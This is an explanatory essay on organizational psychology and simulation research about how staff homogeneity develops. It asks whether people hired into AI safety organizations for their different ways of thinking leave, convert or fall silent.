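# Attraction, selection and attrition: does cognitive diversity hired into AI safety organizations last?

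## The model and the question

The attraction–selection–attrition model is a theory in organizational psychology about why the members of an organization come to resemble one another. The American psychologist Benjamin Schneider developed it in the early 1980s, presented it in 1985 as president of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, and published the best-known version, "The People Make the Place", in 1987. In this model, people apply to organizations that seem to suit them, the organizations hire the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over the years the staff grows more alike, which is a problem for an employer who hires someone because she thinks differently.

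In a hypothetical case, an AI safety organization with forty research and policy staff hires an official from a public-health department. She knows less about machine learning than anyone else there, but her colleagues want her because she reasons differently about risk. They tend to start from an argument about what a very capable AI system might do, while she starts from surveillance data and asks who is already getting hurt and which precautions the public will tolerate for more than a few months.

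Three years later, she may have left. If she stayed, she may have come to agree with her colleagues, or she may still disagree but have stopped saying so. In both cases the staff list looks the same, and the hire looks like a success.

### Schneider's argument

The cycle begins with founders, who hire people to pursue their goals. Schein (1983) described how entrepreneurs create the cultures of the companies they start. A textbook chapter, eCampusOntario's *Creating and Maintaining Organizational Culture*, traces a young company's rules, structure and early hires to the way its founders want to do business. In a 1995 update of the model, Schneider, Harold Goldstein and D. Brent Smith found some support for the idea that founders and top managers have a lasting effect through the cycle, though they called the support indirect.

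Schneider based the attraction part of the model on research into why people like each other and how they choose careers. *ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004) retraces his reasoning. In experiments with fictitious strangers, people liked a stranger more when they shared a larger proportion of their attitudes. In job-choice research, people's favorite employer had a "personality" close to their own. Schneider inferred that people look for workplaces full of people like themselves.

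The evidence for this step is shaky. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988) showed students two videotaped recruitment interviews, one for a company that rewarded individual performance and one for a company that rewarded collective effort, and had them accept one of two job offers. Of the fourteen psychological needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between the students who chose each company. Billsberry studied 621 real applicants to nine British utility companies. Their values seemed to match those of the companies they applied to, but the match disappeared when he controlled for the kind of work they were seeking. People may well choose a line of work before they choose an employer. If AI safety is similar, much of the sorting happens when someone decides to work on AI risk, before they apply to any organization.

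Selection narrows the range further, even if nobody intends it to. Bretz and colleagues pointed out that recruiters habitually return to the same universities, use the same tests and keep the same minimum scores, so the people who get through tend to share the traits those filters select for.

Then some of the new hires leave. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, a forerunner of the 1987 article, noted that most individual turnover comes early in a job, and argued that people who find themselves unlike their colleagues choose to leave. The cycle depends on selective attrition, meaning that misfits leave at a higher rate than everyone else. If people leave without regard to fit, the mix of those who remain stays roughly the same, apart from chance. A misfit here is only a member whose relevant traits, values or beliefs differ markedly from the common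 ones, so even the best performer can be a misfit.

Together, the steps imply that members of an organization become more alike over time than chance would make them. Schneider and his co-authors named this the homogeneity hypothesis in 1995. Schneider, Smith and colleagues later reported support for it in *Personality and organizations*, based on the personalities of about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations.

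Schneider worried that growing similarity would make organizations less able to adapt. An organization full of people who came for what it already does will settle into a narrow niche, and when the world around it changes, nobody inside will be well placed to notice or to do something else. Bretz and colleagues described the sequence he had in mind as stagnation, decline and eventual demise, unless someone works against the forces that produce the similarity. Similarity also has benefits, since like-minded people can work together very comfortably. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarized a large literature in which diversity at work can raise conflict, weaken cohesion and increase turnover, but also goes along with more innovation and better strategic decisions.

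As a remedy, Schneider (1983) held in *Work Context Interactions, Work Climate and Turnover*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research, that organizations must attract, select and retain newcomers who do not share the prevailing norms and who push for change. By his own account, however, such newcomers are the least likely to apply or get an offer and the most likely to quit. The public-health official is the kind of newcomer he recommends, and his model predicts that she will probably leave.

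Schneider's later advice to managers does not obviously help her. In *People Management in Work Organizations*, Schneider (2020) told executives to hire carefully for fit with both the company and the job. This advice is compatible with his earlier position if newcomers should fit the organization's goals and work but not its habits of thought. Someone would then have to decide which differences are useful in each candidate.

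### Selection or socialization

Schneider was arguing against many fellow psychologists who explained behavior at work by the situation, meaning the structure of the organization, the pay system, and what colleagues say about the job. The personality psychologist Walter Mischel had stated the general view most sharply in 1968, arguing that traits predict behavior poorly and that behavior varies mostly with conditions. Schneider sided with Kenneth Bowers, who had replied in 1973 that people and situations shape each other.

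Schneider's main complaint was about method. Laboratory experiments assign people to conditions at random, but outside the laboratory people choose their situations and leave bad ones, which Schneider thought mattered most. A survey inside a single company has a related flaw. If the cycle has already made the staff alike, individual differences will seem to explain very little because few are left to measure. In the 1987 article he drew the strong conclusion that people's attributes are the fundamental determinants of how organizations behave, and that goals, technology and structure follow from who is there.

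The model is about who is in an organization and covers much less of what happens to people after they join. Socialization, the process by which newcomers learn and adopt an organization's beliefs, norms and practices, changes the people who stay. A CUNY textbook combines the two, explaining that a company's culture affects whom it hires and that the company then teaches new hires how things are done.

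Schneider thought researchers gave socialization too much credit for making people in an occupation alike. The classic studies had followed police recruits, priests, soldiers, physicians and forest rangers, all of whom were entering rigid occupations with strict selection. Police departments, for example, train recruits in a military manner, but many of those recruits have already served in the military. If they are alike after training, some of that similarity may have existed before it.

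If an organization's staff think alike, selection could have produced that, but so could years of persuasion. Schneider and his co-authors acknowledged in their study of managers that the literature on socialization predicts homogeneity as much as their own theory does. One of the studies that Billsberry listed in support of the model shows people changing. Theodore Newcomb found that many students from conservative families who entered a liberal women's college adopted liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance, so the student body could become more uniform without anyone leaving.

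Both processes probably run together. In his 1982 paper, Schneider cited long-term research in which people's intellectual flexibility predicted how complex their jobs were ten years later, while the complexity of their jobs also affected their flexibility. Other work over ten years showed that rewarding jobs strengthened the values that had led people to choose them. At one point in the 1982 paper, Schneider even wrote of a cycle of attraction, selection, socialization and attrition, though the model's usual name leaves out socialization.

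### Departure, conversion and silence

An organization can lose the difference it hired in three ways.

*Departure* means that the person leaves, and it is the only one of the three in Schneider's model. *Conversion* means that the person's beliefs or approach really change toward the prevailing ones. *Silence* means that the person keeps the differing view but stops voicing it or acting on it.

A headcount shows how many people have left, but not how many of those who stayed have adopted the common view or stopped voicing their own. In another example with invented numbers, an organization hires ten people for their unusual ways of thinking. After three years, three have left, and the personnel office reports 70% retention. Of the seven who stayed, three have come to share the common view, and two others still disagree but no longer say so. Only two of the original ten are still doing what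 they were hired to do, but the retention figure would be the same if all seven were.

Conversion is often a good thing. The public-health official may change her mind because her colleagues' arguments are better than hers, or because agreeing is easier than being the one who slows every meeting down. The two cases look much the same to others, and quite possibly to her. Either way, the organization has one fewer person who approaches the problem differently, so a loss of difference is a separate matter from a loss of quality. The gap between her and her colleagues also closes if they take up her methods, and then the hire has done what everyone wanted.

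Silence is in one respect the easiest of the three to reverse, because people still hold the view and someone could ask them for it. It may also be the hardest to spot, because the people who could report it are the ones keeping quiet.

### Which differences

The official's value to the organization is the cognitive diversity they add, meaning differences among members in beliefs, knowledge, and ways of framing and solving problems. Most research on similarity in organizations has measured other characteristics.

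Schneider was interested in personality and vocational interests, while others in his tradition, such as Billsberry, compared values. Most diversity research has been on attributes that are easy to observe. Jackson and Chung cited a 2003 review which found that 89% of the group-composition effects reported in recent studies involved such attributes, most commonly age, sex, education, job function, tenure and ethnicity. Schneider and his co-authors wrote in 1995 that their predictions should hold equally well for demographic and personality diversity. They did not extend this claim to ways of reasoning, and doing so would require separate evidence.

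Jackson and Chung judged the overall link between demographic and psychological attributes to be weak. They noted that people's choice of studies is associated with their cognitive style, and that age is associated with how adults solve problems. They saw little evidence that cognitive style varies with gender or ethnicity, although they thought the experiences associated with both were likely to affect a person's perspective. An organization could therefore hire a demographically varied staff who all reason alike, or a demographically similar staff who reason differently.

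Values are also distinct from beliefs. The official may care as much as her colleagues do about preventing mass deaths but disagree with them entirely about how likely AI is to cause any, how soon, and what would count as a warning. She would look like a perfect fit on a values questionnaire. Studies that find people leaving over a mismatch in values therefore do not show that people leave over a mismatch in beliefs, though it is a reasonable guess that they do.

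Her colleagues may also be reacting to her occupation rather than her reasoning. People sort each other into groups on very little information, and Jackson and Chung warned that researchers can attribute friction to personality when it comes from rivalry between occupations. If she leaves, it could be because everyone treated her as "the public-health person", whatever she thought.

### Organizations with a mission

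The model also predicts that organizations will go on differing from one another while each grows more uniform inside, because each attracts and keeps its own sort of person. Schneider has always been fond of this prediction. In 2020 he wrote that accounting firms differ from advertising agencies because different people go into them, and that the merger of Chrysler and Mercedes failed because the two companies had different kinds of people.

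Whether a departure counts as a loss depends on whether we are looking at variety within an organization or across the field. A field of five organizations has five approaches whether each organization contains all five or each has a different one. But colleagues in a mixed organization can disagree before a decision is made, while disagreement between uniform organizations may come only after both have published, or never. If the public-health official resigns and joins another AI safety group, only her employer loses her, but if she goes back to public health, the field loses her too. And if people sort themselves by line of work more than by employer, as Billsberry's applicants did, the organizations in one field could all draw the same kind of person, leaving little variety between them as well.

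A mission-driven organization exists to advance a stated purpose and recruits people partly for their commitment to it, which is called mission alignment. In AI safety, this usually means wanting to reduce severe risks from AI. Screening for mission alignment is sensible, since people who do not care about the purpose are unlikely to serve it well. It also closely resembles the cycle Schneider described, in which founders choose successors who share their goals. Yet these organizations also have reason to want independent judgement, because they are trying to foresee the failures of a technology that changes within months, and researchers who share assumptions tend to miss the same things.

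Writers on hiring distinguish between culture fit and culture add. Hiring for culture fit favors candidates who match the organization's existing values, norms or style. Hiring for culture add favors candidates who share its core commitments and bring something it lacks, which requires interviewers to tell a core commitment from an ordinary belief. This is hard in AI safety because most people who want to spend their careers on severe risks from AI already think those risks are large, so a test of commitment is partly a test of belief.

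The judgement is even harder because a committed newcomer may lack context, meaning accumulated knowledge of the field's ideas, vocabulary and people. When the official asks at her interview why anyone expects an AI system to resist being switched off, the interviewer has about an hour to work out whether she hasn't read the arguments, has read them and found them weak, or doesn't care very much.

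## Formal models of how differences disappear

Suppose the AI safety organization is pleased with its public-health official and recruits people like her every year. Whether this changes how the staff think in the long run depends on how quickly such people arrive, leave and change their minds. Simple arithmetic shows how those rates combine.

### A staff of one hundred

Suppose an organization has 100 people, most of whom reason in the common way and a minority of whom reason differently. Each year, 20% of the minority leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 15% of the remaining minority members convert to the common approach. Finally, the organization fills the empty posts, and 20% of the recruits come from the minority. These rates are illustrative, though field studies of departure and research on newcomers give some idea of real ones.

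Write m for the minority's share of the staff at the start of a year. Of those people, 80% stay, and 85% of the stayers keep their approach, so 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of the minority carries over. The leavers make up 0.20m + 0.10(1 − m) of the staff, which simplifies to 0.10 + 0.10m. A fifth of their replacements come from the minority, which adds 0.02 + 0.02m. The share a year later, m′, is therefore

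m′ = 0.68m + 0.02 + 0.02m = 0.70m + 0.02

The share stops changing when m′ = m, which requires 0.30m = 0.02, so m is about 0.067, or 6.7%. An organization that starts with 20 minority members has 16 after one year, about 11 after three and about 9 after five. It ends up with six or seven, even though its recruiters hit their 20% target every year.

Changing the assumptions shows where the loss comes from.

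| Assumptions | Next year's share | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves at 10%, nobody converts | 0.90m + 0.02 | 20% |
| Unequal exit only | 0.82m + 0.02 | 11.1% |
| Conversion only, everyone leaves at 10% | 0.765m + 0.02 | 8.5% |
| Unequal exit and conversion | 0.70m + 0.02 | 6.7% |
| Both, but only 10% of recruits are from the minority | 0.69m + 0.01 | 3.2% |
| Both, and the staff grows by half each year | (0.70m + 0.12) / 1.5 | 15% |

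At these rates, conversion alone reduces the minority's share more than unequal exit alone. If Schneider is right that a small minority attracts fewer applicants like itself, the 6.7% case could easily become the 3.2% case. To keep the minority at 20% of the staff with the original exit and conversion rates, the organization would have to draw 53% of its recruits from the minority.

The growing organization looks much healthier at 15%, but its minority members leave and convert at the same rates as those in the organization of constant size. In both, only 31% of minority hires are still there and still think differently after three years (0.68 cubed). The growing organization hires so many people that recent recruits make up for the losses. At the end of each year, about 55% of its minority members have just joined, compared with 32% in the organization of constant size. Once growth stops,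 the share falls from 15% to 12.5% in a year and to 9.5% in three. Managers may then look for a recent cause, even though the rates of loss have not changed.

In this model, if people convert but everyone leaves at the same rate, doubling that rate from 10% to 20% raises the minority's long-run share from 8.5% to 12.5%. Conversion takes time, and when turnover is higher, fewer people stay long enough to convert.

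### March's model of mutual learning

These figures don't depend on whether the minority's approach is any good, so they can't show whether losing it matters. For that we need a model in which beliefs can be right or wrong. James March, an organization theorist at Stanford, built one in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He used "exploration" to mean searching for new possibilities and "exploitation" to mean using what an organization already knows.

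Reality in the simulation is a list of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every fact, which can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). Their starting beliefs are random, so on average they are no more accurate than chance. The organization also has a code, which is its official view of the world, embodied in its procedures, norms and rules. The code starts with no opinion on any of the facts.

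In each period, where the code contains a belief that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability p1, the socialization rate. The organization also revises the code toward the majority view among members whose beliefs match reality on more points than the code does, at a rate that depends on p2. If p2 is 0.5 and, on some point, the members of this better-informed group who disagree with the code outnumber those who agree by three, the chance that the code stays the same is 0.5 cubed, or one in eight.

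Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly, so beliefs improve only because the organization copies its better-informed members and everyone else copies the organization. March ran each setting 80 times and averaged the results.

With a fixed staff and an unchanging reality, differences always disappear because everyone ends up agreeing with the code on every point. After that, nothing changes. The settings affect how much of the final consensus is true.

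Slow socialization produced more accurate final beliefs than fast socialization. Copying the code helps most people in the short run, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member's beliefs. But the organization can only learn from people whose beliefs differ from the code. If p1 is 0.9, people drop almost all their differing beliefs within a period or two, and the correct ones can disappear before the organization has adopted them. The best results by far came from a low p1 and a high p2, meaning an organization that learns quickly from people who are slow to conform.

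March also mixed fast learners (p1 of 0.9) with slow learners (p1 of 0.1). At any given average rate, the mixed staff ended with more accurate beliefs than a staff who all learned at that rate. Before the organization reached consensus, the slow learners contributed most of the useful variety, while the fast learners gained most of the resulting knowledge. Fast learners did better when slow learners were present, but the reverse was not true.

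The public-health official would be a slow learner if she went on doubting her colleagues' assumptions for years. She might be less accurate than they are on most points, but the organization could still learn from the few on which she was right. But March noted that individuals have no obvious incentive to learn slowly when everyone else is learning quickly, so an organization that leaves the choice to them will probably get too few slow learners.

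He then added turnover. In each period, every member leaves with probability p3, and a newcomer with random beliefs replaces anyone who leaves. Under slow socialization (p1 of 0.1), turnover made the code less accurate after 20 periods, because people left before the organization had made good use of what they knew. Under fast socialization (p1 of 0.9), moderate turnover made the code more accurate. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the code already contained what those people knew, and newcomers were occasionally right where the code was wrong.

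Turnover mattered more when reality changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each period. With no turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first, then fell until it was no better than guessing, because everyone had come to agree and so nobody disputed beliefs that had become outdated. With 10% turnover per period, the code stayed moderately accurate.

### Random and selective departures

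Schneider expected turnover to make an organization more uniform and less able to adapt, while March found that it could keep an organization adaptable. They made opposite assumptions about who leaves and who arrives.

In March's model, the people who leave are a random sample of the staff, and recruits' beliefs are unrelated to the organization's code. In Schneider's cycle, both departures and hiring depend on fit. March wrote that turnover would be a much less useful source of new ideas if recruits were closer to the code.

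Both effects appear in the organization of 100. With conversion only and everyone leaving at 10%, the minority share is 8.5%. Doubling the exit rate for everyone raises the share to 12.5%, as March would expect, while doubling it only for the minority lowers the share to 6.7%, as Schneider would expect. Equal turnover cannot raise the minority above its share of recruits, so it adds little diversity to an organization that hires few unusual people.

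March's assumption about departures fits when people leave for reasons unrelated to what they think, such as the end of a fixed-term contract or a partner's new job in another city. Schneider's fits when people leave because they keep losing the same argument, or because nobody asks them to work on anything important. For hiring, March's assumption fits a young organization that takes people from many fields and has not settled on a type of recruit, while Schneider's fits one that recruits from among friends of the staff or graduates of a few training programs. An organization can also combine random departures with selective hiring. It then grows more uniform without driving anyone out, because it replaces each unusual person who happens to leave with a more conventional one.

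Harrison and Carroll (2021; first published 2006) simulated hiring, socialization and departure together in *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, building on their 1991 model. They assumed that an organization's culture depends on who enters and leaves and how fast it grows, as well as on what it teaches its members. They found that these movements of people are central to shaping the culture, and that studying socialization alone misses some surprising effects.

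They also applied the model to mergers, where managers want two staffs to become one. LaPlante (2006) reported that the strongest effects came from selective hiring, socialization by management, and what the modelers called alienation, the degree to which people who do not fit come to leave of their own accord. Colleagues might ignore such a person, or a manager might hand out unpleasant assignments until the person quits. Carroll cautioned that the finding depended on the assumptions of a theoretical model and that managers might prefer other options. If the finding holds, an employer who hired someone for her differences could lose her after a few snubs and unpleasant assignments, even if nobody decided to let her go.

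March measured how accurate an organization's beliefs became, while Harrison and Carroll studied how an organization passes on its culture. A change that helps an organization pass on its culture can make its beliefs less accurate, and vice versa.

### Why organizations screen for shared beliefs

*On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) shows how people can come to hire others like themselves without being motivated by prejudice or a wish for comfort. In its economic model, people hold different beliefs about the right course of action, and performance depends on making correct decisions. A manager who is convinced that one course is right prefers employees who believe the same, because the manager can trust them to choose it without supervision. Applicants reason the same way about where to work. Shared beliefs arise first from these choices, often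 without anyone intending it, and then from what people learn by working together.

The effect is strongest where employees make important decisions and the manager has strong beliefs. It is also stronger in older and more successful firms, and among more important employees. Many AI safety organizations could fit much of this description, since they give researchers wide discretion over questions that the founders consider extremely serious. If so, their concern with getting the answer right would make them more inclined to screen for people who agree with them.

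In the working-paper version, Van den Steen also concluded that, from an outsider's perspective, firms on average invest too much in making their staff alike. The manager sees a shared belief as a sign of good judgement, but an outsider who does not know which belief is right has no reason to. Reviewing the earlier work in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, Li and Van den Steen (2019) noted that shared beliefs allow more delegation and less monitoring, but also lead to less experimentation and less gathering of information.

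Li and Van den Steen's own model is about unspoken disagreement. Its key assumption is that people can't see what their colleagues believe, so they judge one another by what they do. If an organization values certain beliefs, people who lack them have a reason to act as though they held them. They may even criticize colleagues who step out of line, since staying quiet could give them away. More people therefore seem to agree than really do. The model implies that such norms are more likely in attractive organizations, where people have more to lose by not fitting in, and for behavior that demands little of them, such as nodding along in a meeting.

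Because so much of this kind of agreement is pretense, a culture can change quite suddenly. The 6.7% in the organization of 100 includes any silent members.

### Agreement on the truth and agreement on an error

In March's simulation, people become more knowledgeable and more alike at the same time. We would therefore see growing agreement in an organization whether it was learning well or badly.

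An error can become permanent when most of the better-informed members are wrong on a particular point, even though they are right more often than the code overall. The organization copies their view into the code, the rest of the staff copy the code, and soon nobody holds the correct belief. If the official's colleagues persuade her that a certain precaution is pointless, their unanimity afterwards doesn't show whether she learned something true or was the last person who could have corrected them.

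People who agree can be wrong even if they were right before. When March let reality change and allowed no turnover, people continued to agree perfectly while their beliefs became less accurate. Van den Steen pointed out that performance may influence culture, rather than the reverse, since success can strengthen shared beliefs. A successful organization with a like-minded staff may therefore wrongly conclude that it succeeded because its staff think alike.

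March's organization can also identify the people who know more than the code, which real organizations often cannot do. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, rebuilt the simulation to test other ways of choosing whom the organization learns from. In Rodan's version, an elite group sets policy, and the organization can promote people to it for their knowledge or for their years of service. In a stable world, relying partly on seniority did little harm, because long-serving members had absorbed a fairly accurate code. In a changing world, the more the organization relied on seniority, the less it learned. When seniority was the only criterion, the organization could not learn even in a stable world.

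AI safety organizations can score their staff on some beliefs, such as forecasts of how the next models will perform on a given test, but not yet on beliefs about how systems far more capable than today's will behave. They need some other standard for deciding whom to listen to on those questions. If that standard is seniority or agreement with the prevailing view, March's argument for keeping dissenters loses much of its force, because the organization cannot tell which dissenters, if any, are right.

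### How differences can last

Many models of social influence cannot explain why any differences survive. *Cultural Integration and Differentiation in Groups and Organizations*, by Mäs, Flache and Kitts, notes that in an important class of these models, everyone ends up with the same opinions as long as influence can pass, directly or indirectly, between any two people. Some modelers avoided this result by assuming that people who are too dissimilar don't influence each other at all, but even a slight influence between them is enough to bring uniformity back.

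Mäs and colleagues placed each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and tested two forces that could preserve differences. One is distancing, where people move their opinions away from those of colleagues who are very unlike them. Distancing tends to split a group into two extreme camps if opinions start far apart; otherwise the group drifts into consensus. The other is a desire to be unique, which leads people who feel too much like everyone else to change their opinions a little in a random direction. This desire is strongest when most people agree, and it produces several groups with moderate differences.

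If real organizations work like this, a few mildly unusual recruits will probably come to think like their colleagues, while a large and very different group could end up in conflict with everyone else. The desire for uniqueness would be more pleasant for an employer than conflict, but it creates new differences at random and would not preserve the particular ones the recruits brought.

Who talks to whom also matters. Carroll and Harrison, in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, simulated an organization in which every member influences every other, and the strength of each tie changes with how similar the two people are. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, replaced March's code with direct learning between colleagues in groups of seven. Each person has only a handful of contacts and tends to adopt the majority view among those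 who are doing better. Fang and colleagues varied the proportion of links that ran between groups.

They also made the problem harder than March's by dividing 100 beliefs into blocks of five and having a block count only if all five were right. Real approaches to a problem may work more like this. Someone who borrows one of the public-health official's conclusions without the reasoning that goes with it may gain nothing.

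Long-run results were best when about 10% of links crossed between groups. With more cross-links, people learned faster, but their beliefs became alike sooner and they settled on worse ones. When everyone was connected to everyone else, the average score was only about 37 out of 100. Nearly isolated groups kept their different beliefs for a long time but also did poorly, because good ideas rarely spread beyond the group that had them. Completely isolated groups scored close to zero.

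This gives some support to putting unusual recruits together in a small team with a few regular contacts elsewhere, instead of placing them one to a department. The support is limited because people in the simulation can see whose beliefs perform better, and because nobody joins or leaves. Even in the best arrangement, almost everyone ends up with identical beliefs, so partial separation only gives the organization more time to use its differences before they disappear.

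Lasting variety needs a continuing source. Rodan compared two, one of which was random turnover. In a stable world, the organization learned most when about 1% of its members left in each period. On average, the best level of turnover raised knowledge by 8% in a stable world and by 42% in a changing one. The model's periods do not correspond to months or years, so the 1% figure cannot be used to set personnel policy.

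Turnover also changed the effect of socialization. With almost no turnover, strong socialization reduced learning, as March had found. Once turnover passed 3% per period in a stable world, or 10% in a changing one, strong socialization increased learning, because newcomers brought in variety faster than socialization could remove it, and socialization spread the useful part of what they knew. An organization that keeps hiring people with different ideas can therefore train them thoroughly in its own ideas without reducing how much it learns. The same training would reduce learning in an organization that hired a single unusual cohort and kept it for ten years.

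The other source was experimentation by existing members, who sometimes replaced one of their beliefs with a random one. Rodan tried three rules. The loosest let people experiment on any question, the second only on questions where they themselves had no opinion, and the strictest only on questions where the organization had none. In a changing world, only the loosest rule kept the organization learning. At best, the second rule left the organization's knowledge about 12% of the way from guesswork to perfect accuracy, and the strictest left it less than 10% of the way. Neither rule helped when socialization was strong.

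Although reopening settled questions seems wasteful, an organization's mistakes are among the things it considers settled, and under the strictest rule nobody ever tests them. The official who asks why anyone expects an AI system to resist being switched off is reopening a question her colleagues consider settled. If they welcome her doubts only on undecided matters, she cannot correct the beliefs they already hold, only help them fill gaps.

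## Field studies of similarity inside organizations

Formal models show what follows from given rates of hiring, leaving and persuasion, but researchers have to measure those rates in real workplaces. Most researchers who have tested Schneider's model gave people at many organizations a questionnaire once and checked whether colleagues were more alike than people from different organizations. A few followed the same people for years to see who left.

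### Snapshots of managers

The best-known cross-sectional study, by Schneider and colleagues (1998), covered about 13,000 managers at 142 American organizations. The managers had taken the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a personality questionnaire. Its four scales cover whether people turn their energy outward or inward (extraversion–introversion), rely on their senses or on intuition (sensing–intuition), judge by logic or by personal and social values (thinking–feeling), and mostly judge or mostly observe when they deal with the outside world (judging–perceiving).

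*Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a later replication in Europe, reports that employer accounted for 24% of the variance in the American managers' scores, or 16% after Schneider and colleagues controlled for industry. About a third of the apparent employer effect was therefore due to industry.

Despite these percentages, managers in the same organization differ almost as much as managers across the whole sample. Variance is an average of squared distances, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is its square root. If 24% of a trait's variance lies between organizations, 76% lies inside them. The square root of 0.76 is about 0.87, so the spread inside a typical organization is about 87% of the spread among all managers. If two managers from the whole sample differ by 10 points on average, two from the same organization differ by about 8.7, or 9.2 with the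 16% figure.

Even this may overstate the similarity on any one scale, because the 24% describes all four scales together. One common measure of a combined effect gives 24% for four unrelated scales when employers account for 6.6% of the variance on each. If Schneider and colleagues used that measure, the spread inside an organization was about 97% of the overall spread on each scale.

The European replication covered 2,745 managers from 165 organizations in 30 countries, who took the same questionnaire before a leadership course. Employers accounted for even less of the variance in this sample, between 0.3% and 4.1% depending on the scale, while differences among individuals accounted for at least 92%. Even at 4.1%, the standard deviation within an organization is about 98% of the overall standard deviation.

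The European researchers also directly measured agreement among managers within each organization. Agreement was statistically significant in 39% of the organizations on thinking–feeling, 34% on sensing–intuition, and about 11% on each of the other two scales. The 10–39% range in the paper's abstract is the share of organizations with significant agreement, not the level of agreement within them.

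An organization could fail this test even if its managers were quite alike. Some had only two managers in the sample, who would have to agree almost perfectly for the result to be significant. Between 56% and 68% of countries passed, but larger groups pass more easily, and countries averaged about 92 managers each, compared with 17 for organizations. The test was also lenient in one respect, because it compared each organization with imaginary people whose scores were spread evenly over the whole scale, whereas real managers' scores may cluster even when they have never met. The variance figures are better evidence, and they suggest that managers' personalities depend only a little on where they work.

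The European researchers concluded from the variety they found that Schneider's worry about stagnation was unnecessary, and suggested that managers may complement one another. Their data don't establish either claim, because a company with both introverted and extraverted managers can still be unable to adapt, and a lack of similarity does not show that people make up for one another's weaknesses.

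### Differences between groups and agreement within them

Bradley-Geist and Landis (2012) noted in *Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations* that much of the support for Schneider's hypothesis comes from tests of whether organizations differ in average personality. But organizations can have clearly different averages even when the people inside each one vary almost as much as people in general.

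If two companies each gave 1,000 employees a test of sociability and found averages of 48 and 52, with a standard deviation of 15 at both, the four-point gap would be highly statistically significant. But company would explain less than 2% of the variance in scores, and the standard deviation inside either company would be 99% of that in the two combined, so a new employee at either would meet nearly the full range of people.

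If both companies instead hired only very sociable people, and each had an average score of 80 with a standard deviation of 5, the test would find no difference between them, although each would be far more uniform than the general population. This second case is more worrying for a small field. If all AI safety organizations recruited from the same few training programs, comparing them with each other would reveal nothing unusual, and their uniformity would show only in a comparison with outsiders.

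Bradley-Geist and Landis therefore measured agreement inside groups. According to the European paper, their results still mostly supported homogeneity in both occupations and organizations, although people varied widely on one of the four traits examined. Similarity can thus remain when measured directly, and direct measurement also separates two claims that earlier researchers had treated as one.

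All these studies measured similarity only once, whereas Schneider predicted that it would grow over time. An organization whose managers are alike today may have had equally similar managers when it opened. A single measurement also mixes new hires with long-serving staff, so in a fast-growing organization it could miss a process that takes several years.

### Employer, occupation and chief executive

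Colleagues are similar partly because they do the same kind of work. In *Personality homogeneity in organizations and occupations*, King, Ott-Holland and colleagues (2017) found that people resembled others in both their organization and their occupation, but the resemblance within occupations was significantly greater on two of the five traits measured, neuroticism and extraversion. Their estimates were also smaller than earlier ones. The European paper cites two older studies in which occupation or job also mattered more than employer.

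Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues, in *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, found similarity within both organizations and occupations among 6,582 people from eight organizations and eight occupations. The effect of industry is less clear. Allowing for industry reduced the American figure from 24% to 16%, but in Europe, adding it to a model that already included employers did not improve the model's predictions. The 165 organizations were spread over 51 industries, or only about three per industry, which made the effects of employer and industry hard to separate.

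This fits Billsberry's study of applicants to British utilities, whose match with the company disappeared once he controlled for the kind of work they wanted. It also suggests that an employer looking for variety is more likely to find it in someone from another occupation, such as the public-health official, than in someone doing the same job at a rival organization.

Schneider expected employees to resemble their organization's founders and leaders. In *Embedding Leader Characteristics*, Giberson, Resick and Dickson (2005) compared chief executives with 467 employees at 32 organizations. Employees of the same organization had similar personalities and values, and the organization's profile was related to its leader's personal characteristics. Giberson and colleagues called this initial support for Schneider's idea. However, a board may also choose a chief executive who resembles the staff,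 and measuring everyone only once cannot show whether the leader's characteristics or the staff's came first.

### Departures from bank management teams

To find out whether misfits leave, researchers have to record who was there at the start. Jackson, Brett and colleagues (1991) did this for the top management teams of 93 American bank holding companies in *Some Differences Make a Difference*. They used business directories for 1985 to 1988 to record each executive's age, years with the firm, level of education, field of study, college, military service and experience outside finance. The teams had 3 to 18 members, and seven on average. The researchers had to leave out sex because only 2% of the executives were women.

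Executives on the same team were more alike than executives in general. The clustering effect was about 0.24, on a scale where 0 means that all teams have the same average and 1 means that everyone within a team is the same. Random teams would also score above 0, because their average ages, for example, would differ a little by luck. The score expected from chance alone is roughly the number of teams minus one, divided by the number of executives minus one. With 93 teams and 939 executives, this is 92/938, or about 0.10. A standard correction for chance reduces the effect from 0.24 to about 0.16.

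Socialization at the banks cannot have produced this similarity, because colleagues may change an executive's opinions but not what he studied at college or whether he served in the army. Jackson and colleagues therefore took the clustering as support for selection and attrition. Some of it may also have little to do with liking similar people, for example if a bank recruits mainly from the nearest university.

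About a third of the executives on the 1985 teams had left by 1988. After adjusting for average age, Jackson and colleagues found that seven measures of how mixed a team was explained 22% of the variance in team turnover. Seven measures of how much an individual differed from teammates explained only 4% of the variance in who left. Chance accounts for part of the gap, since seven measures with no real effect would appear to explain about 8% of the variance among 93 teams but only about 1% among 625 individuals. Team turnover is also easier to predict because it averages out many of the accidents that decide whether one person leaves.

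A mixed team may lose its misfits, as Schneider expected, or friction may make everyone more likely to leave. In the second case, the departures do not make the team more uniform, and they have the same effect as the random turnover in March's simulation.

Jackson and colleagues found that teams with a wide range of ages lost more members, but people of an unusual age for their team were no more likely to leave than anyone else. Retirement may be part of the reason, since these teams are more likely to include someone about to retire. People who differed from their teammates in level of education, field of study or experience outside finance were more likely to leave. Jackson and colleagues checked whether these people simply had better prospects elsewhere, but having more education or broader experience did not in itself predict leaving.

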